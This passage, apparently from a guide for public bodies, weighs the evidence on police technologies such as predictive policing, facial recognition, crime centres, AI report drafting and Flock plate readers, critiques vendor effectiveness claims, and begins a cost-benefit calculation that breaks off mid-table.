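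Sending a box to officers prevented about 3 serious property and violent crimes per 1,000 boxes. If each box counts once per shift, a district with 24 boxes a day would have about 26 fewer such crimes a year (24 × 0.003 × 365). Jabri found no sign that crime moved to the surrounding boxes. This is evidence only against displacement over short distances, since displaced crime in Bogotá was spread so thinly across many streets that a local check would have missed it.

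The undelivered boxes all date from the winter after the change, so the result depends on adjusting properly for the season. A larger problem is that the estimate doesn't measure the value of the software. Jabri compared risky places that officers were told to visit with similar places that they were not. An analyst with a map of last month's crimes might have sent them to many of the same places. Without the boxes, the officers would also have spent the time elsewhere and may have prevented some crime there.

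Jabri also examined arrests by race, which most evaluations leave out and which crime counts alone would not show. The boxes had a disproportionate effect on Black people compared with white people in two categories. In serious violent crime, the gap came from a fall in arrests of white people, and in traffic incidents there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people rose.

Patrols can also change the records that the software learns from, and the effect depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter robberies, the box's score falls and the patrols move on. Officers find traffic offences by looking for them, so a program that learned from those offences would raise a box's score each time it sent a patrol there. PredPol's list of crimes in this jurisdiction did not include traffic offences.

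### Robbery series in Milan

The Italian program KeyCrime predicts what particular groups of robbers will do next. Mario Venturi, a Milan police officer with long experience of commercial robberies, noticed that the same people kept robbing similar shops in similar ways. He wrote the program in his spare time, and it became fully operational in January 2008. Mastrobuoni tested whether it helped the police solve robberies.

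Two police forces patrol Milan. The Polizia used KeyCrime and the Carabinieri did not. The city has three sectors, and about every six hours the two forces swap sectors, so it is close to chance which of them is responsible when a robbery happens. A simple comparison could still mislead, because one force might just be better. Mastrobuoni therefore used the first robbery in each series as a baseline, since KeyCrime knows nothing about a group that has not yet struck:

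1. For first robberies, the two forces solved about the same share.
2. For later robberies in a series, those in the Polizia's sector were 8 percentage points more likely to be solved.
3. The difference between these differences, about 8 points, is the estimated effect.

The gain is large relative to the overall clearance rate of 14%, and a second check supports it. The Polizia interviewed victims about a day after a robbery, so the predictions could not reflect that robbery on the day it happened. The Polizia's advantage appeared only after the predictions were updated, and the Carabinieri's results did not change at that point.

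This is the most convincing of the predictive policing studies, but it measures robberies solved. The evidence that KeyCrime reduced the number of robberies is weaker. Bank robberies in Milan had been rising relative to other large Italian cities, and the trend reversed sharply at about the time KeyCrime started. Regression to the mean is most likely in comparisons like this one, where a single city adopts a program after a rise. The 8-point estimate also includes the effect of the officers who ran the program.

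The result may not carry over to other crimes. About 60% of the repeat robbers struck again within a week, and only about 13 groups were active in a typical month, so the Polizia could focus on a small number of people with settled habits. Such a program would have far fewer repeat patterns to use in a city where most thefts are one-off acts by different people.

### Whether patrols follow the predictions

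Chicago bought another program, HunchLab, in 2017. For each eight-hour shift, it showed officers four boxes of about 300 by 300 metres in each police beat. It picked the boxes at random but favoured riskier ones. Kapustin and colleagues used this randomness to measure how the map affected patrols. They matched 34,884 boxes officers saw with the same number of similar boxes they did not see, often the same box on another day of the same week, and used GPS records from police cars to track where officers went.

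The department encouraged commanders to have officers spend an extra 10 to 15 minutes in the nearest box when they were not answering calls. Showing a box increased the time officers spent there by 0.2 minutes per shift, or 2%. In the two most responsive districts, the increase was about 0.4 minutes.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extra officer time when a box is shown | 0.2 minutes |
| Change in gunfire alerts per extra minute | −22% |
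| Implied change in gunfire alerts when a box is shown | about −4% |

The estimate in the second row is very uncertain and does not differ significantly from zero. Even if it is right, the map's benefit is small because officers barely changed their routes. If they had stayed even five minutes longer, the effect could have been substantial.

Commanders may have had good reasons to ignore the map, for example if they knew that patrols did little good in their district. Kapustin and colleagues found no relationship between how closely a district followed the map and how much an extra minute of patrol achieved there, but their estimates are too noisy to rule one out.

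How police used the predictions probably explains much of the difference between these results. Venturi built KeyCrime for work he knew, and his unit turned its predictions into instructions about specific groups. HunchLab came from an outside company and gave officers a new set of boxes every shift. The evaluators' interests also matter, since researchers with a stake in PredPol ran its Los Angeles trial. Jabri and Mastrobuoni had no such stake and still found benefits.

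### Facial recognition in 268 cities

Police departments usually defend facial recognition with examples of suspects it helped identify, but a more ambitious claim is that it reduces violence. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a notice from the German crime-prevention congress Deutscher Präventionstag, summarises a study of 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. The study found lower rates of homicide and felony violence after cities adopted the technology, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Cities that adopted earlier had larger reductions, and the researchers infer that the benefits grow over time.

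The researchers used difference-in-differences regressions with "multiway fixed effects", which add further sets of constants to the older standard method. Unless the researchers took special care, such regressions make forbidden comparisons, in which early adopters serve as the baseline for late adopters. If effects grow over time, the early adopters are still improving, so the late adopters' results look worse than they were. The regressions could therefore exaggerate the gap between early and late adopters and understate the overall benefit.

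The estimates could equally overstate the benefit. Cities that bought facial recognition in the 2000s may have had larger or better-funded police forces, and homicide there may have been falling faster for other reasons. Parallel trends is a strong assumption over 24 years. Early adopters also started with the oldest and presumably least accurate software, so it would be a little surprising if the software had helped them most.

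Estimating each cohort separately would help distinguish these explanations. If early and late adopters had similar reductions after three years of use, and the reductions kept growing, the researchers' interpretation would be more plausible. If early adopters already had much larger reductions after three years, the difference would more likely come from the cities or the period. No one seems to have published these estimates.

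Adoption dates are also hard to establish, because police forces do not always disclose that they use facial recognition. When Boston banned the technology in 2020, the city said its police had never used it, but records obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union showed that detectives had.

### Bans in Massachusetts

*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, avoids the problem of secret adoption by studying bans, which have public dates. Eight Massachusetts cities banned police use of facial recognition between June 2019 and December 2021. The thesis compares crime in those cities with crime in the rest of a sample of 293, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and a simpler regression. If facial recognition prevents crime, crime should rise after a ban.

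The results depend heavily on whether the data are monthly, quarterly or yearly:

| Estimated change after a ban, per 100,000 residents | Per month | Per quarter | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle theft | −4.2 | +8.3 | +13.8 |
| Robbery | −3.3* | −0.6 | −6.6 |
| Simple assault | −7.4 | +6.4 | +35.5* |
| Property damage | +1.6 | +5.5 | +2.9 |

Only the two starred estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level, and they have opposite signs. The estimated monthly fall in robbery is larger than the eight cities' average robbery rate before the bans (2.6), so it is hard to believe the bans caused it. With only eight adopters, the standard errors are also likely to be too small.

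A more basic problem with using the bans as a test is that four of the eight may have changed nothing. Taliaferro lists the police forces that had asked the state to run photographs through its database of driving licences. Boston, Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville are on the list, but Easthampton, Northampton, Springfield and Worcester had no recorded requests. Including those four dilutes any measured effect.

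Taliaferro concludes that the police should stop using the technology until there is better evidence. That may be a reasonable view of who should carry the burden of proof, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that facial recognition does nothing. Gao's thesis on Chicago's 2013 rollout found that vehicle theft was lower when the police used facial recognition, but it found no relationship for seven other types of crime, so the one link could easily be due to chance.

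Whether detectives solve the cases in which they run a search would be a better outcome for facial recognition than citywide crime. Offenders who do not know that the police use the tool would not be deterred by it, so its effect on citywide crime would have to come mainly from arrests. Comparing cases with and without a search would not be enough, because detectives can search only when they have a usable picture of a face. A department could instead introduce the tool to its detective units in random order.

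### Chicago's crime centres and shootings

Chicago opened real-time crime centres in its police districts from early 2017, after homicides had risen by 58% in a year. Each centre combined gunshot alerts, camera feeds and HunchLab's prediction boxes with a civilian crime analyst, and the district commander received a daily briefing. The stated aims included reducing crime, responding faster and solving more cases.

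Kapustin and colleagues studied the first six districts to get centres. These were the city's most violent, so no other district was a natural comparison. The researchers built a comparison from weighted mixes of other districts or of those districts' smaller beats. For each outcome, they chose the method by testing how well each one predicted the outcome in months before the centres opened.

| Period after the first centres opened | Estimated change in shootings |
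|---|---|
| First month | −32% |
| First two months | −25% |
| First three months | −21% |
| Six months and later | Smaller and no longer clear |

Arrests and the use of force did not change detectably in the first three months, so the early gains do not seem to have come from heavier enforcement. By six months, drug arrests were 72% higher than expected, and the reduction in shootings was fading. Kapustin and colleagues interpret this pattern as a real improvement in management that districts found hard to sustain.

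The main alternative explanation is regression to the mean, because the city chose the districts with the most gun violence and the largest recent increases. If shootings there fell back from the 2016 peak a few months sooner than elsewhere, the estimates would show a large early benefit that then disappeared. Comparing them with a weighted mix of other districts that matched the earlier rise would remove some of this error, but districts this extreme are hard to match.

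The evaluators were also not fully independent, because they belonged to the University of Chicago Crime Lab, whose staff worked as the centres' first analysts. They disclose this and openly report that the effect faded.

The 21% estimate covers the whole package and cannot be credited to the centres or the gunshot detectors alone, because they arrived at about the same time. The studies of gunshot detection in Chicago found no visible effect on shootings, but they averaged over much longer periods, which would have diluted a gain that lasted three months.

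An earlier evaluation by Hollywood and colleagues estimated that the centres cut shootings by 8.7% across the first two groups of districts. Kapustin and colleagues criticise its use of a two-way fixed effects regression because the rollout was staggered and the effects probably differed between districts. They add that the regression does not account for how unusual the first districts were.

### Chicago's crime centres and clearance

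*Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (Arietti, 2023) used monthly data for 23 districts from 2013 to 2019, by which time 20 had a centre. With a centre, clearance rates were 5% higher for violent crime, 12% higher for property crime and 11% higher overall. These are relative changes, so a 5% rise takes the clearance rate for violent crime from about 40% to 42%.

The overall figure is the least informative of the three. Besides violent and property crime, it includes offences such as drug and weapons crimes. Subtracting the first two categories from Arietti's totals shows how different the rest are:

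| Monthly average per district | Reported | Cleared | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 295 | 117 | 40% |
| Property crime | 448 | 74 | 17% |
| All other offences in the total | 105 | 96 | 91% |
| Total | 848 | 287 | 34% |

Police usually record a drug offence because they have caught someone, so the case is solved almost as soon as it is recorded. If the other offences rose by half and nothing else changed, the overall clearance rate would go from 34% to 37%, a relative increase of 10%. That would account for nearly all of the estimated effect, even if police solved no more robberies or burglaries. The other offences could have risen that much, given the increase in drug arrests in the first six districts.

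The results for violent and property crime are also fragile. Almost half of the cleared violent crimes and about a quarter of the cleared property crimes were "exceptional" clearances, in which the police had enough evidence for an arrest but could not make one, for instance because the suspect had died. When Arietti left these out, neither effect was statistically significant. A centre could increase exceptional clearances by supplying evidence, but so could a change in how detectives close old files.

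Three features of the model add to the doubt. It has a single indicator for whether a district has a centre, so it compares late adopters with early ones. It assumes that lasting differences in clearance rates between districts are unrelated to when they got centres, although the city gave centres to its most violent districts first. It also adjusts for gunshot detection and the number of cameras, which expanded along with the centres, so it may remove part of the centres' effect. These problems could bias the estimate in different directions. Arietti's data would allow a better test that estimates the effect separately for each cohort of districts up to February 2019, when the last group got centres and only three districts without one were left for comparison.

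She also cites a Miami study by Guerette and Przeszlowski, in which violent crimes had 66% higher odds of being solved if a crime centre helped with the investigation. The study compares cases that received help with cases that did not. If staff helped mainly when a camera had been nearby, those cases would have been easier to solve anyway.

### Technology centres for detectives

Chicago launched a second kind of centre in 2019, for detectives who investigate homicides and other shootings. Specialists at these Area Technology Centers find video, convert it to usable formats and compile it for prosecutors. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *More and better video evidence for police investigations of shootings* (2025) reports that detectives readily adopted the service and that investigations came to include much more video and other digital evidence.

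It is unknown whether the centres solved more cases, because the pilot period had too few homicides to estimate the effect with any precision. HunchLab, by contrast, had tens of thousands of lotteries but almost no use. The interviews suggest that prosecutors increasingly expect well-prepared video in homicide cases. This keeps demand for the service high, but some of the extra evidence may go into meeting a higher standard instead of solving more cases.

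### Report writing

The benefit claimed for report-writing tools is the simplest of the four, since time is easy to count. Axon, the largest maker of body cameras, sells Draft One, which turns a camera's audio into a draft report. In Axon's press release, an officer at a department testing the product said that officers spent 82% less time writing reports.

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested whether Draft One saves officers time in Manchester, New Hampshire, in a trial with a preregistered analysis. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured the time between opening a report and submitting it, using the department's records system. The trial's 755 reports showed no significant time saving, and neither did a difference-in-differences analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year.

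The intervals below follow from the published estimates and standard errors:

| Reports included | Average without the tool | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 (the registered analysis) | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 minutes | +3 minutes | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

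The registered analysis is weak. An 82% saving on 111 minutes would be 91 minutes, which is inside the first interval. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes, but it was about 519, probably because a few officers opened a report and finished it days later.

The other analyses are much more informative. Leaving out long reports is slightly risky, because the tool might affect which reports are long. A version that avoids this by keeping all 755 reports and using logarithms estimates a saving of 2%, with an interval from a 20% saving to a 20% increase. This is strong evidence against a saving of 82%, but the analysis could easily fail to detect a saving of 10%.

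Part of the disagreement may come from what each side timed. Besides writing the account, officers enter details of every person and item of property, which Draft One does not do. If a report takes 50 minutes and the written account takes 10 of them, cutting the account by 82% saves about 8 minutes, or 16% of the total. The trial could not have ruled out a saving of that size. If the account took 30 minutes, the saving would be about 25 minutes, and the trial would almost certainly have detected it.

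The times logged by the records system also included time officers spent answering other calls. Measuring only the time spent typing or editing would give a much more precise estimate. The hospital study of software that drafts clinical notes measured editing time, and it also found little or no saving.

The trial covered one department for a few weeks in 2024 and used a version of Draft One built on GPT-4. Newer models probably write better drafts, but they would not shorten the data entry. The trial excluded officers who did not want to take part, which should have favoured the tool if the volunteers were keener on it. Adams and colleagues suggest the benefit might appear later in the process, if supervisors send fewer reports back for correction. A department could check this from its own records by comparing the share of reports returned to officers with and without the tool.

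## Reading a vendor's effectiveness claim

Public bodies often first hear of a system through a supplier's figure, like the 82% saving in report-writing time in Axon's press release, which came from one officer. These figures usually describe what happened after a purchase, and a buyer needs to know what the purchase caused. Five questions help to find out:

1. Which outcome does the figure measure? Arrests, recovered cars and cleared cases are intermediate results, and a rate can rise because its bottom number fell.
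2. What does the supplier compare that outcome with?
3. Which period does the figure cover, and who picked the start and end dates?
4. Who chose the customers in the sample?
5. Who holds the data, and could an outsider repeat the calculation?

With the answers, the buyer can write out the missing half of the claim: without the system, this outcome would have been so much, in this place, in these months. It is often hard to believe once someone has written it down. Flock Safety, which sells plate readers, has published an example of each common type of claim:

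| Type | Flock's claim | What has to be true for it to be an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before–after | Oakland's violent-crime clearance rate rose 11% | The rate would have stayed the same without the cameras |
| Correlation across customers | One more camera per officer goes with a 9.1% higher clearance rate | Agencies with few cameras would match those with many if they bought more |
| Customer survey | Cameras helped in 20% of cleared cases | Staff know which cases they would otherwise have failed to clear |
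| Involvement | The cameras assisted in 55 Oakland cases | Police would have solved none of the 55 without them |

### Oakland and the choice of dates

Flock Safety (2025) used monthly FBI figures for Oakland from January 2022 to December 2024. Police there began using the cameras in about August 2024, so the "after" period lasted roughly five months. The clearance rate had been drifting down before that, and Flock describes a nearly instant jump afterwards, but an unusually low rate tends to recover by itself. Police also introduced the cameras during a joint operation with the California Highway Patrol. Flock says its analysis took the extra enforcement into account but does not explain how. The FBI publishes the same figures for other departments, so adding a few comparison cities would have been easy.

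Flock counts 55 cases solved by arrest over seven months, or about eight a month. The company does not say how many were violent crimes.

The choice of dates can affect a claimed benefit more than the product does. Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024) checked several of Flock's case studies. San Marino, a wealthy town near Los Angeles, installed the cameras in June 2020. Residential burglaries from January to May fell from 32 in 2020 to 7 in 2021, and Flock credited its technology with a 70% fall in all crime. But the town had 60 residential burglaries in all of 2019 and 63 in all of 2023. At the 2019 rate, there would be 25 in five months, so the baseline of 32 was already high. The police chief agreed that the 70% figure was inaccurate, though he found the cameras helpful for identifying suspects.

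Flock advertised a 43% fall in crime in one neighbourhood of Dayton, Ohio, between the spring and summer of 2018 and the same months of 2020. Flock's cameras arrived in March 2020, and crime fell by 28% between 2019 and 2020. If the neighbourhood had 100 crimes in the 2018 period, it had 57 in 2020 and about 79 in 2019 (57 ÷ 0.72). Nearly half of the advertised fall came before the cameras, and the rest coincided with the start of the pandemic.

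Flock also advertised a 22% fall in violent crime in one Fort Worth neighbourhood between 2019 and 2021. When Forbes pointed out that serious crime across the city rose by 5% between 2021 and 2023, a Flock spokesman blamed "black swan events" such as the pandemic. The pandemic may explain the rise, but it could also explain the earlier fall. The spokesman added that the case studies were meant to show how different communities use the technology, and that Flock does not claim other cities would see the same results.

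A 2022 baseline makes almost any measure against car theft look more effective than it is, because theft was near its peak that year. NPR's *San Francisco's car crime has plunged. How much credit does Flock deserve?* (2026) reports that car thefts in the city were almost 59% lower in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2022. A supplier of steering-wheel locks could cite the same drop as evidence that its product works.

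### Correlation across customers

Flock Safety made its most ambitious claims in *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*, a paper it released in early 2024. The company surveyed its police customers between April and June 2023, kept the 123 agencies whose answers were detailed enough, combined those answers with FBI data and ran regressions. One additional camera per sworn officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate.

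The 9.1% figure sounds larger than it is because it is for one additional camera per officer. That would be 100 more cameras in a department of 100 officers, but the median agency in the 2026 national study had 23 after a year. If the relationship is linear, 23 cameras in a department of 100 officers are associated with a 2.1% higher clearance rate (0.23 × 9.1%), such as 30.6% instead of 30%.

Even the 2.1% may not be an effect of the cameras. The survey asked each agency only once, so the analysis compares different agencies rather than tracking changes within each one. Departments with many cameras per officer may be in prosperous suburbs, with few crimes and more time to spend on each. In the press release, which SecurityInformed reprinted, Flock wrote that a typical agency "may expect" the 9.1% increase. In its longer account, the company is more careful and calls for further research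 on changes before and after adoption.

The outcome measure is also unclear. Flock's description of the method refers to "ALPR-assisted clearance rates", which count cases that plate readers helped to solve. If that was the measure, it would rise with the number of cameras even if police would have solved all of those cases without them.

Flock then applied its results to all its customers and estimated that its technology solves 700,000 crimes a year, about 10% of reported crime in the United States. In 2026, Flock Safety's website still carried the claim in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024).

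### How Flock made the 2024 paper

The press release said that independent criminologists at two Texas universities had overseen and validated the research. IPVM, a trade publication that tests surveillance equipment, reports that the paper lists two authors, both Flock employees, and acknowledges the criminologists as consultants. One of the criminologists, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, praised the company's openness and "academic approach" in the press release.

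About six weeks later, Nhan gave a different account to the news site 404 Media. Koebler (2024), in *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, quotes him saying he "would have done things much differently". Nhan had also concluded that police departments' information was too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis, and had switched to interviews for his own follow-up research. Techdirt's *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime…* (2024) also quotes him saying that he joined the study late and had concerns about its framing. Flock had described the data to him as a starting point for more research.

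Emails that Koebler obtained show Flock recommending particular police departments for the next paper. In one, Nhan told a department that he would like data with a "big swing" between the periods before and after adoption. Choosing departments this way may be harmless for illustrative interviews, but it would invalidate a measurement of the cameras' effect. Even if the cameras do nothing and crime rises and falls at random across 100 departments, the ten with the largest falls will show a large swing.

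Flock's spokesman offered the 2024 paper to Forbes as evidence that the company's cameras work. Forbes asked six criminal justice academics about the paper, and all of them found its conclusions and the marketing based on them problematic. Jeffrey Fagan of Columbia University doubted that it would survive peer review. The sociologist Sarah Brayne objected that Flock's customers "are not a random sample".

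### A census of customers

Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 700 police agencies in 43 states. Agencies that track the technology's results gave counts, and the others estimated percentages. Flock weighted the answers by each agency's cleared cases in FBI data, so a large department's 10% counts for more than a small one's. Flock concluded that its technology was involved in about 20% of the cases its customers cleared.

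The weighting is sensible, but it cannot correct errors in officers' guesses. Although Flock found that the respondents matched its customers in population size, they may have differed in enthusiasm. Agencies that had cancelled were no longer customers, so they were unlikely to be in the sample.

The survey also casts doubt on the 2024 claim. Flock estimates that its customers' jurisdictions have a little over 40% of the country's crime. If these agencies clear cases at the same rate as others, 20% of their clearances is about 8% of clearances nationally (0.2 × 0.4). That would be 8% of reported crime if police solved every case, and less than 3% if they solved a third. At that rate, the 10% claim would require Flock to have helped in about three-quarters of its customers' cleared cases. The 2024 analysis left out minor offences, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is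 very wide.

Flock also estimates that its technology helps police find about 10,000 missing people a year. The company recalculated the estimate 1,000 times with different random samples of the responding agencies and got results between 8,000 and 19,600. This range reflects which agencies happened to answer. It doesn't account for the missing people who would have come home or been found without a camera. The company's total of one million supported investigations, which it describes as a directional estimate, has the same limitation.

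### Cases the system was "involved in"

The survey's figure for stolen cars is the most striking: 42% of the agencies that answered said Flock was involved in at least half of their recoveries. Suppose a city recovers 100 stolen cars and the cameras played some part in 60 of them, but police or owners would have found 50 of those 60 anyway:

| Recovered cars | With cameras | Without cameras |
|---|---|---|
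| Cameras involved | 60 | 50 |
| Cameras not involved | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The cameras were involved in 60 of the city's 100 recoveries. The city would have recovered 90 cars without them, so they added 10, an increase of 11%. Involvement usually sets only an upper limit on how many recoveries the cameras caused. The cameras may have sped up the other 50 recoveries they were involved in, which is a separate and smaller benefit.

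Cities can often narrow the range by using their recovery rate from before they had cameras. Flock compares its 42% with the national clearance rate for vehicle theft, 9.2%, but that rate counts solved cases, and police recover many cars without arresting anyone. According to state data in Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines*, Coloradans got back about 86% of stolen vehicles in 2023, the year before Denver installed its Flock cameras. If 86 of every 100 stolen cars are already recovered, a new system can add at most 14 recoveries.

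This also explains how the survey can be consistent with the 2026 national study, in which Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable improvement in recovery across all stolen cars. An officer who finds an abandoned car may well have searched for its plate in Flock's database first, and that search counts as involvement even if a resident's phone call led the officer to the car.

Involvement figures from different suppliers can add up to more than 100%. A single robbery arrest might follow a gunshot alert, a plate-reader search and a clip that a crime centre pulled from a shop's camera. If all three suppliers count the arrest, a council that adds up their figures will count it three times.

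### Flock's summary of the 2026 study

The national study is better evidence than anything Flock has produced itself, and the company has publicised it widely. Here is how Flock Safety's summary compares with what Mourtgos and Adams reported:

| Result | Mourtgos and Adams | Flock's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | Down 11% | Down 11%, in the headline |
| Thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% | Missing |
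| Clearance by arrest | Up 15.9%, with a rise before activation that weakens the case for the cameras | Up 15.9%, "a real gain" |
| Recovery, all stolen cars | No detectable improvement | Missing |
| Recovery time, recovered cars only | About seven hours sooner | Missing |

After calling the increase in arrests meaningful, Flock briefly mentioned that the researchers "noted that arrests had been rising before the deployment timeframe". It left out that Mourtgos and Adams, in the working paper's abstract, which West quotes, describe this early rise as "weakening causal attribution to the cameras". Flock also wrote that arrests rose by 15.9%, but that is the rise in the clearance rate. The number of arrests probably rose by only about 3%.

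Flock repeated the survey's 42% instead of giving the recovery results. A reader would think the study and the survey both show that cameras increase the number of stolen cars recovered.

Mourtgos and Adams's City Journal article about their study, written for a general audience, covers the early rise in arrests and the recovery results but omits that thefts had also started falling before activation. That result bears on the headline number, so a buyer needs the working paper.

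### Critics' figures

Opponents of the cameras also make before–after comparisons. Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* compares the city's clearance rates in 2021 and 2025 and concludes that surveillance has not improved them. The clearance rate went from 25.5% to 25.4% for robbery, from 10.7% to 11.6% for burglary, and from 53.4% to 48.0% for homicide.

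There is no comparison city, so nobody knows what the rates would have been without the cameras. The measured change also depends on the starting year. Atlanta police cleared 9.9% of vehicle thefts in 2021, 3.9% in 2024, after a wave of Kia thefts, and 10.2% in 2025. The rate barely changed from 2021 to 2025, but a vendor could start from 2024 and advertise a 160% increase.

These figures also could not have revealed an effect of the size Flock claims. A 9.1% increase would raise the homicide clearance rate by 4.9 points, from 53.4% to 58.3%, but the rate varied by 13.9 points in those five years for no obvious technological reason. The police chief gave the 2025 rate as 77.55%, while the rate in the FBI's data is 48.0%. An evaluator would have to resolve that difference before estimating any effect.

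The number of cameras is also uncertain. The article's "eightfold" growth refers to cameras of many makes whose footage officers can view through software owned by Axon. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* describes this growth as an eightfold increase in Flock cameras, but neither Flock nor the police have said how many Flock cameras the Atlanta area has.

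The Atlanta data are more useful for assessing claims that a system was involved in solving cases. The head of the Atlanta Police Foundation told the city council that the camera network solves nearly all major homicide cases. Cameras may have been used in most solved cases, but if they had been decisive in most of them, the clearance rate should have risen well above its level before the network grew, unless homicides had otherwise become far harder to solve.

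Denver offers a more interesting test because it switched its cameras off. The city installed more than 100 starting in May 2024, and the contract expired at the end of March 2026. Police recorded 439 vehicle thefts in April 2025 and 312 in April 2026, a fall of 29%. A city councillor who had opposed the cameras said she was not surprised that thefts had not risen.

The same report gives the statewide change, which makes a comparison possible. Thefts in Colorado fell by 39%, or 521 vehicles, so the state had about 1,336 in April 2025 (521 ÷ 0.39) and 815 a year later. Subtracting Denver leaves the rest of the state:

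| Vehicle thefts | April 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | 439 | 312 | −29% |
| Rest of Colorado | 897 | 503 | −44% |
| Denver, had it matched the rest of Colorado | 439 | 246 | −44% |

Denver had 66 more thefts, or 27% more, than it would have had if it had kept pace. With a comparison group added, the critics' own figures suggest that the cameras prevented thefts.

This is still weak evidence. Chance variation in the counts alone gives a 95% interval of 6% to 52% more thefts, and the real uncertainty is larger because the estimate comes from a single city. More importantly, the cameras were on for eleven of the twelve months between the two Aprils, so Denver may have fallen behind the rest of the state well before the switch-off, for example because it had made its easiest gains earlier. Axios' *Reported car thefts plummet in Denver* (2025) describes the city's auto-theft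 team and a scheme for tracking stolen cars by GPS, both started after the 2022 peak and before the period in the table. Comparing Denver with the rest of Colorado month by month, from 2025 until the replacement cameras come on, would show whether the gap opened in April 2026.

Nearby cities would be useful comparisons only if they changed nothing else. Denver's neighbor Aurora kept its plate readers, and thefts there were down 43.5% for the year by 12 April 2026. But City of Aurora (2026) also credits a new policy that lets officers chase suspected stolen cars. Thefts were also falling statewide before Denver's cameras were turned off. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado auto theft down 34 percent in 2025* reports a 39% drop between July 2025 and February 2026.

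### Depending on the supplier's data

The best study of fixed plate readers depends on Flock's list of activation dates, and no public body has a similar list, so a buyer who ignored all research involving a supplier would miss that study.

A company that holds the adoption dates can release some customers' records and withhold others, or refuse a researcher whose last paper was unwelcome. A researcher who hopes for next year's data therefore has a reason to soften criticism. There is no sign that this happened in the 2026 study, whose results on recoveries were awkward for Flock. Flock has been less open elsewhere. IPVM, a party to the dispute, quotes the American Civil Liberties Union as saying that Flock refused to let IPVM obtain one of its readers for testing, although IPVM had tested all of Flock's major competitors.

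The supplier's records may also contain errors, and outsiders have nothing to check them against. This is partly why Mourtgos and Adams could not tell whether wrong dates explained the early rise in arrests.

Several precautions would reduce these risks while still letting researchers use the data. The supplier can provide its complete customer list, with activation and cancellation dates, and let the researchers decide which agencies to study. Cancellations matter because activists at DeFlock have counted 91 municipalities that cancelled or paused their Flock contracts, mostly over privacy and security. Researchers can check a random sample of perhaps 30 dates against the agencies' own invoices and alert logs. A written agreement can give them the right to publish whatever they find and let other researchers repeat the analysis with the same records. Mourtgos and Adams themselves want communities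 to demand data access for independent evaluation.

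## From an effect to a net benefit

Even a reliable estimate that a system cuts thefts by some percentage doesn't tell a council whether to buy it. The council has to set the value of that effect against everything the system costs, including costs that never appear on an invoice:

net benefit = (events avoided × value of each) + staff time saved − subscription − staff time spent on alerts − harm from errors and misuse

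Every term in the net benefit has to cover the same period, here a year, and be measured against the same alternative, here a city without plate readers.

### What a theft costs

*In Broad Daylight* (Heaton, 2014) puts the average cost of a vehicle theft in the United States at $9,533. The figure uses 2010 data, and consumer prices have risen by about half since then, so $14,000 is a reasonable value today.

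Other sources give broadly similar figures. The Common Sense Institute's *The Economic Consequences of Increased Motor Vehicle Theft Rates* values the 46,568 vehicles stolen in Colorado in 2022 at $530 million, or about $11,400 each. That overstates the owners' losses, since most stolen cars are recovered, but it leaves out police and court time. The UK Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) puts the cost per theft at £19,510 in 2019–20 prices, including £2,750 that people spend in anticipation of theft, on things like car alarms and insurance administration. Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, advise deciding case by case whether to include such spending, because people are unlikely to cut it when crime falls only slightly. Without it, the cost is £16,760, or about $21,000 at the exchange rate of the time.

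Haslam and colleagues also leave out insurance payouts, which move the loss from the owner to the insurer without adding to it. Their unit costs apply to all crimes, including unreported ones, so an analyst using police figures has to scale up the number of crimes. If police record one robbery in four, a 5% fall in 50,000 recorded robberies means 2,500 fewer recorded robberies and 10,000 fewer in total. Heaton's figures cover only reported crimes, so an analyst can apply them to police counts without scaling.

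The cost of crime is disputed. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites estimates of the country's annual cost of crime that range from $690 billion to $3.41 trillion. Vehicle theft is one of the easier crimes to price, because most of the cost is the car. In the British figures, physical and emotional harm makes up £590 of the £16,760 cost of a vehicle theft, but more than half the cost of a homicide. The same calculation for a gunshot detector would depend much more on disputed values.

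### Plate readers in a city with 1,000 thefts

An invented city of about 510,000 people would have 1,000 vehicle thefts a year without the cameras, at the FBI's 2025 national rate of 197 per 100,000 residents.

Shaw Local's *DeKalb police could contract with Flock Safety* (2026) reports a typical price of $3,000 per camera per year, or $1,500 if the city already owns the camera. Flock Safety's (2025) quote for Flagstaff, Arizona, is $112,000 a year for 36 cameras, about $3,100 each before tax. Suppose the city rents 100 cameras, roughly as many as Denver had, for $300,000 a year.

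Staff time is harder to estimate. Suppose officers respond to ten alerts a day, and each takes two officers half an hour. That is 3,650 officer-hours a year, or about $274,000 at $75 an hour. The calculation sets staff time saved at zero because there is no good measurement of it for plate readers. The cost of a theft already includes police time, so adding the police time saved by preventing a theft would count it twice.

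| | 11% fall | 5.5% fall | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts avoided | 110 | 55 | 0 |
| Value at $14,000 each | $1,540,000 | $770,000 | $0 |
| Subscription | −$300,000 | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
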